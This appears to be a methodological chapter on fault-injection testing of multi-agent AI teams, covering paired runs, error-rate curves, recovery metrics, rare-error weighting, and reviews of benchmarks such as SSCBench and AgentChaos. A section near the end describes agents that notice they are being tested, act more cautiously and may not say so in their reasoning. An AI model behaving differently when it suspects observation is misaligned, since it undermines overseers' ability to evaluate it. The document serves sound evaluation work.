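Agents that train together may adapt to one another's particular errors. In the earlier courier example, suppose the courier goes to dock B by mistake in 4% of deliveries and to dock C in 1%. The second agent learns to wait at B and rescues 80% of the misplaced parcels. If a new courier has the two rates reversed, the overall error rate is still 5%, but the second agent rescues only 20% of the misplaced parcels, fewer than the 50% it would rescue on average by choosing between the two docks at random.

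None of the experiments above tested this directly by pairing trained agents with new partners. The closest evidence comes from the junction task, where Mguni and colleagues changed the pattern of faults between training and evaluation. MARTA performed worse after the change, even though its Switcher had exposed the team to a range of faults. New partners could cause a larger drop, because they may differ in intended behaviour as well as errors.

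Training with several partners that make different errors should reduce this problem. If half of the couriers usually err towards B and half towards C, the second agent has no reason to prefer either dock at first. Once it has seen a courier go to B by mistake, there is an 80% chance that this courier usually errs towards B. By waiting there, the agent can expect to rescue 68% of that courier's later misplaced parcels, compared with 80% with a familiar partner and 20% if it applied the wrong habit. The agent must remember each partner's mistakes to do this, so a policy that responds only to the current situation could not learn this strategy.

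## How to design and interpret a robustness test

Many of the experiments described so far lack a comparison that would make their results easier to interpret. Payne, for example, does not describe any nuclear crisis simulations with the accident rule switched off. An experimenter who controls the errors can add such comparisons.

### A test procedure

Suppose an operator wants to test a team in which a purchasing agent orders stock, a warehouse agent stores it and an accounting agent pays for it. The test has six steps.

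1. Log every action when an agent selects it, and separately log what actually happens.
2. Choose an error model, using measured frequencies where possible.
3. Place a small program between the agents and their environment. It passes most actions on unchanged and replaces the rest with wrong ones drawn from the error model.
4. Run the tasks without errors, then at several error rates, from well below the expected rate to well above it.
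5. Pair each run that contains errors with an error-free run of the same task from the same starting point.
6. Repeat the test with a different agent making the errors, and vary which agents find out about them.

The test needs to cover several error rates because performance can collapse abruptly. In the joint project with 30 agents, joining stops being a best response at an error rate of about 0.99% per action. Testing only at 0 and 10% would reveal the collapse but not the error rate at which it begins.

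The log of what happens should come from the system that the action affects, because the agent's own software may lack that information. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted a language-model agent's tool calls with crashes and lost responses, and recorded the effects in the target system. When Xu switched off the step that checks the target after a crash, no action took effect twice. But in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the agent's software had no way to determine whether the action had taken effect.

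The replacement program should also record whether each planned error occurred, since a run may end before reaching it. Zhou and colleagues counted only faults that reached their target. They also sent the error-free runs through the same program, so its presence could not explain any difference between runs with and without errors.

With a language-model agent, the operator can create a matched pair by saving the state just before an action and continuing from it twice, once with the action the agent chose and once with a wrong one. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a similar tool, which keeps all but one of the agent's tool responses the same in both runs. Pairing can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an error lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 680 unpaired runs with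 the error and 680 without it. If the two runs in a pair have different outcomes only 7% of the time, about 220 pairs are enough.

Random sampling can make two continuations diverge even without an error, so some pairs should consist of two error-free runs to measure how much difference arises by chance. To compare several systems, the operator can give them all the same schedule of errors, as Babu and Agrawal (2026) did in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*. When each system could make only one recovery attempt, the system that chose a remedy to suit the fault succeeded in 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for the system that simply tried again.

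The operator must also decide what the erring agent sees afterwards. Suppose the purchasing agent selects an order for 10 crates and the program sends one for 100. If the agent's history shows the order for 100 as its own, the test simulates a slip made while writing the order. If it shows the order for 10, the test simulates a transmission fault, which the agent can discover only from its consequences. This choice can decide the outcome, as with contrite tit-for-tat, which recovers quickly when the erring agent knows which action it executed but falls into prolonged retaliation when it doesn't.

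Warning agents that errors are possible and introducing errors are separate changes, so a complete test has four conditions: neither change, errors only, a warning only, and both. If agents are more forgiving with a warning than without one when no errors occur, the warning caused the difference.

### What to measure

The main result is a curve of average performance against the error rate. Its slope near zero shows how much performance falls for each small increase in the error rate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always intend to cooperate have an average payoff of 3 − ε − ε², where ε is the error rate per action. The slope at zero is −1, so an error rate of 0.1% lowers the average by about 0.001. The slope is −2 for two contrite agents and −5 for two agents playing win-stay, lose-shift. Each slope matches in size the pair's total loss from one isolated mistake.

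For two tit-for-tat agents, the slope also depends on match length, because a feud continues until another error occurs. The slope is −5.5 in matches of 10 rounds and −50.5 in matches of 100. The operator should therefore report the episode length with the slope.

Recovery time is the number of steps from an error until performance returns to the level of the paired error-free run and stays there for a set period. Without the set period, an agent in a tit-for-tat feud would seem to recover almost immediately, because it receives 5 points in every second round. Some runs never recover, and leaving them out would make the system look better than it is. The share of runs that recover within a fixed number of steps is a safer measure to report.

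Recovery rates can mislead when they leave out undetected failures. Babu and Agrawal define theirs as the share of detected failures from which the system recovers. Suppose one system detects 20 of 100 failures and recovers from 19, while another detects 90 and recovers from 72. The first scores 95% and the second 80%, although the first leaves 81 failures unresolved and the second 28. Babu and Agrawal also report the share of completed outputs that are wrong without the system detecting it, which would expose the failures the first system misses.

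People may have to find the error before anyone can repair the damage. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting one wrong figure into a demand forecast, measuring the total financial loss, and then timing how long a human manager takes to trace the resulting plans back to that figure.

The operator can describe the worst outcomes by reporting how often the loss exceeds a fixed limit and the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes.

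The last measure is how much each agent could gain by changing its strategy when errors occur. At a 10% error rate, two agents that always intend to cooperate do better than two tit-for-tat agents. But either cooperator could raise its payoff from 2.89 to 4.41 points per round by always defecting. An agent facing tit-for-tat, however, does best by always cooperating, which also raises its partner's payoff.

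Nobody can calculate the best alternative for most language-model agents. The operator can instead try a range of instructions, or train one agent while the others stay fixed. The largest gain found this way is a lower bound on the largest possible gain. It also helps to measure off-path regret, which reveals bad responses to situations too rare to affect the average.

### Separating direct loss from reaction loss

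To separate the two kinds of loss, the operator compares three conditions. In the first, no errors occur. In the second, errors occur but all the agents otherwise act as they did in the first. In the third, errors occur and the agents respond freely.

For two tit-for-tat agents with 10% errors, the average payoffs in these conditions are 3, 2.89 and 2.25. The errors therefore reduce the payoff by 0.11 directly, and the agents' reactions to them reduce it by another 0.64, or 85% of the total loss. Halving the error rate would leave the long-run average at 2.25, but making the agents respond more forgivingly could recover most of the 0.64.

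With software agents, the operator can create the middle condition by replaying the actions the agents selected in the error-free run. Some of those actions may no longer be possible. For example, the warehouse agent can't unload a delivery if the purchasing agent's order never went out. The replay should then follow the original plan as far as possible, and the operator should report how often it had to depart from the plan.

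Reaction loss can also be negative. Suppose a courier delivers a parcel worth 10 to the wrong dock, and a second agent spends 2 to rescue it. The direct loss is 10 and the reaction loss is −8, for a total loss of 2. Reporting only the total would hide how much the team depends on the second agent.

### Testing rare errors

At realistic error rates, most ordinary test runs contain no errors, so they can't be used to measure how the agents respond to errors. If a run has 50 actions and each action has a 0.1% chance of error, 4.8% of runs will contain exactly one error and 0.12% will contain two or more. Observing 1,000 runs with exactly one error would take about 21,000 ordinary runs.

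The operator can use less compute by running episodes with exactly one error, at a randomly chosen action. Such episodes make up about 98% of those that contain any error. The operator then combines their results with those of error-free runs, weighting each group by how often it would occur in use.

Suppose the team succeeds in 96% of error-free episodes and 70% of episodes with one error. At an error rate of 0.1%, these two groups contribute 0.951 × 96% + 0.048 × 70%, or about 94.6 percentage points, to the overall success rate. Episodes with more errors are untested, but they could add at most 0.12 points. The same runs also give estimates for other error rates.

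| Error rate per action | Episodes with no error | With one error | With two or more | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.001% | 95.9% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.12% | 94.6% to 94.8% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 30.6% | 8.9% | 79.5% to 88.4% |

At 1%, the range is too wide to be useful, so the operator would also need runs with two or more errors.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. If half of all errors lead straight to another, as in the two-state model above, single errors make up only about half of the cases. Copies of the same model may also err together. In either case, the operator should insert clusters of errors drawn from the error model instead of one error at a time.

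Weights also let the operator concentrate test errors on the most dangerous actions. Suppose 10% of the team's actions are payments, but the operator puts half of the test errors there. Errors in payments cause the task to fail 80% of the time, and other errors 10% of the time, so the raw failure rate in the test is 45%. The operator corrects this by weighting each result by that error type's expected share in use divided by its share in the test. Payment errors get a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and the others 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which gives a failure rate of 17%. Very large weights are a warning sign because a few runs then largely determine the estimate.

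If a test of *n* independent runs finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it works because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. With 3,000 runs, the upper limit is about 0.1%.

The rule gives a tighter bound when every test run contains an error. If none of 3,000 episodes with one error each ends in disaster, the disaster rate for such episodes is below 0.1%. Only 4.8% of ordinary episodes contain exactly one error, so single errors would cause a disaster in less than about one ordinary episode in 21,000. Showing this with ordinary runs would take about 63,000 of them. Episodes with two or more errors need separate tests, because they could still lead to disaster in up to 0.12% of all episodes.

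Repeating similar runs provides less assurance than running the same number of independent tests. Xu found no repeated actions in 200 tests with the full set of safeguards, which would put the rate below about 1.5% if the tests were independent. But the tests used only 42 distinct actions proposed by the models. If the outcome depends entirely on the proposed action, the upper limit on the rate is at best about 7%.

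### What current tools inject

Most existing tools imitate failures of the services that agents rely on. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) makes tools time out, refuse requests because of a rate limit, or return incomplete or reformatted data. *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* (AgentChaos) describes a tool with 65 preset faults that alter the responses an agent's software receives from its language model. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces the work of a team of agents and can delay, drop or shorten their messages. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects 15 types of fault, and its experiments come closest to a test of action errors.

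| Source | Action errors | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | None | Timeouts, rate limits, incomplete or outdated data, changed data formats |
| AgentChaos | Shortened or garbled tool calls, wrong values in tool calls | Server errors, timeouts, damaged text from the model |
| Seyedghorban and colleagues | Outgoing messages dropped or shortened | Delays, timeouts, missing tools, malformed tool output |
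| Jia and colleagues | Wrong tool, wrong argument, malformed call, repeated or misdirected message | Lost memory, invented facts, unworkable plans, faulty instructions |

Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In Gupta's benchmark, ε measures how much the wording of a task changes, not how often an action goes wrong. Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Agents that simply alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults, while agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. This difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Gupta tested only two tool fault rates, zero and about 17.5% of calls, so we don't know how steeply performance changes at fault rates near zero.

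Jia and colleagues rewrote agents' tool calls before they reached the tool. For example, an agent orders a silk scarf, but the tool receives an order for wool socks. The tool returns a message that no wool socks were found, and the agent can repeat its original request. Errors that produce such a message are relatively easy to handle. In MetaGPT, a system that writes code, 92% to 97% of runs still succeeded after a wrong argument or a malformed call, compared with 72% to 78% after a call to the wrong tool. In Camel, which shopped on a simulated website, between 68% and 82% of runs succeeded after each of the three errors.

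Jia and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how the systems are organised, but each system worked on different tasks. Their robustness score also has a weakness, because they ran each task only once without faults. The score is the share of the tasks a system solved in those runs that it still solves with faults. Camel solved at most 38% of its tasks without faults, so it may have solved some of them by luck.

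Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task. If it repeats the tasks it solved, it will succeed on about 80% of them, even without a fault. A robustness score of 76% would then mean that the fault lowered success by 4 percentage points, not 24. Repeating the solved tasks without faults gives the correct baseline.

AgentChaos compared five agent systems and found that less obvious faults often did more harm. Agents usually noticed server errors and retried, but shortened responses looked like valid output. Shortened responses caused the largest fall in performance, yet attempts to diagnose this fault from the agents' output succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

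In the developers' figures for a set of coding tasks, the ranking of systems by robustness varied with the language model, although they describe it as identical across all four models. MapCoder, which works in a fixed sequence of steps, always lost the most, between 46 and 49 percentage points. But EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, and the second most with each of the other three.

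Seyedghorban and colleagues tested delays rather than action errors. They delayed one model response or one message by a second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. On average, the task took 48 seconds longer after the delayed response and 59 seconds longer after the delayed message, but the medians were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds. A few very long runs probably account for much of the averages. Agents can do the same task differently each time, so some of the extra time may be unrelated to the delay. Comparing pairs of runs without an added delay would show how much the time varies anyway.

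### When a fault test supports its claim

A test can show that an agent acted on false information without showing why. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 1,191 runs with injected faults, using five language models in simulated shops and airlines. In one of the four types of fault, an agent changed a flight reservation and the tool reported success, but the software had discarded the change. This is an action error concealed from the agent by the false report. The other three types altered the data a tool returned, so they are closer to perception errors.

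In the main analysis of the reservation fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. Most of these agents had seen no evidence against it at that point. Only 17 had seen the unchanged reservation before they first relied on the report, while 27 saw it afterwards and 57 never did. The 101 runs show that the false report spread into the agents' later work, but only those 17 runs are evidence about whether agents disregard contrary evidence.

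The models differed greatly in whether they checked the reservation. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation and relied on the report in all 30 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report only once. A small detail of the setting also mattered in a separate comparison: agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs when the tool's interface didn't prompt them to read the reservation again, and in 76 of 115 when it did.

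He et al. recommend recording, in every run, when the contrary evidence arrived and when the agent first used the affected information. An operator should also distinguish between an agent preventing a mistake, changing its mind later, and repairing the damage. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false report at the end, but this didn't undo what they had already told the customer or done because of the report.

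The best automated method tested identified the exact step at which an agent first relied on the false information in only 51% of cases. An operator who uses a language model to analyse the logs should therefore have people check a sample, including runs in which the contrary evidence never appeared, because the automated methods did worst on those.

### Making injected errors realistic

Injected errors may differ from the errors agents make in use, and the choice of error can change which design looks best. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that hierarchical teams lost only 5.5% of their performance when the experimenters put mistakes into agents' responses, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. Zhou and colleagues instead dropped or altered messages, and hierarchical teams succeeded in only 3.2% of runs with faults.

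Many tools use a language model to write plausible errors. *Aegis*, for example, describes a method that fitted errors to their context in successful runs and produced 9,533 labelled examples. Plausible errors are better than random ones, but they may not be the ones agents actually make.

The best way to make injected errors realistic is to collect real errors from logs and replay them in the situations where they occurred. The operator can then check whether the agents recover equally often from natural and injected errors. If they recover from 60% of natural errors but 80% of injected ones in the same situations, the injected errors are too easy. If few natural errors are available, the operator can test several plausible error models to see how much the conclusion depends on which one is used.

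### Agents that notice the test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and frequent faults make that suspicion more likely. One AgentChaos setting injects a fault in 30% of model calls, which would produce about 15 faults in a 50-call episode. An agent that encounters so many faults might reasonably conclude that something is wrong with its whole environment and become more cautious than usual. Injecting only one error per episode avoids much of this problem.

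An agent may also notice that its history contains an action it would never have written. The operator can search the agents' messages and reasoning for remarks about tests or tampering, and compare runs with and without them. An agent may still notice without saying so, because its written reasoning may be incomplete. A stronger check is to compare the test with naturally occurring errors. The agents should also have the same prompts and tools as in ordinary use, since Reid and colleagues warn that even a small change to a prompt can alter how a team behaves.

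### Partners that adapt

A test with fixed partners can make a vulnerable strategy look robust. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, does very well against a partner that defects only by mistake, but a partner can learn to exploit it by defecting every second round. If the test ends before the partner learns this, tit-for-two-tats will seem safe.

Repeating the measurements after the partners have adapted to the errors shows whether a short test overestimates performance. Learning agents can adapt through further training with errors present. The operator can let language-model agents keep their memory across many episodes, or add a partner instructed to exploit forgiveness. If performance falls, the difference between the early and late results is the size of the overestimate. Measuring how much each agent could gain by changing strategy can give an earlier warning, because a partner could eventually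 learn a change that brings a large gain.

### Rare disasters behind a good average

Suppose errors occur in 500 of every 10,000 episodes. One team loses 1 point in each of those episodes. Another loses nothing in 499 of them and 500 points in the remaining one. Both teams lose 0.05 points per episode on average, but a test of 1,000 ordinary episodes has about a 90% chance of missing the second team's 500-point loss.

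A test can report the worst outcomes only if it finds them, so the operator should search deliberately for harmful errors, starting with irreversible actions such as payments and deletions. This search shows how bad an error could be, but estimating how often it would happen requires the error model and weights described above.

If a simulation differs from real use, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor that reflects how far the operator trusts the simulation. This doesn't work when the test finds no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. In that case, it is better to multiply the upper limit from the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, that limit is 0.1%, so a safety factor of 5 gives a planning figure of 0.5%. The safety factor is a judgement. The operator can replace it with evidence by testing first in simulation,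 then in an isolated copy of the real system, then in a small trial with close human supervision, and comparing the failure rates at each stage.
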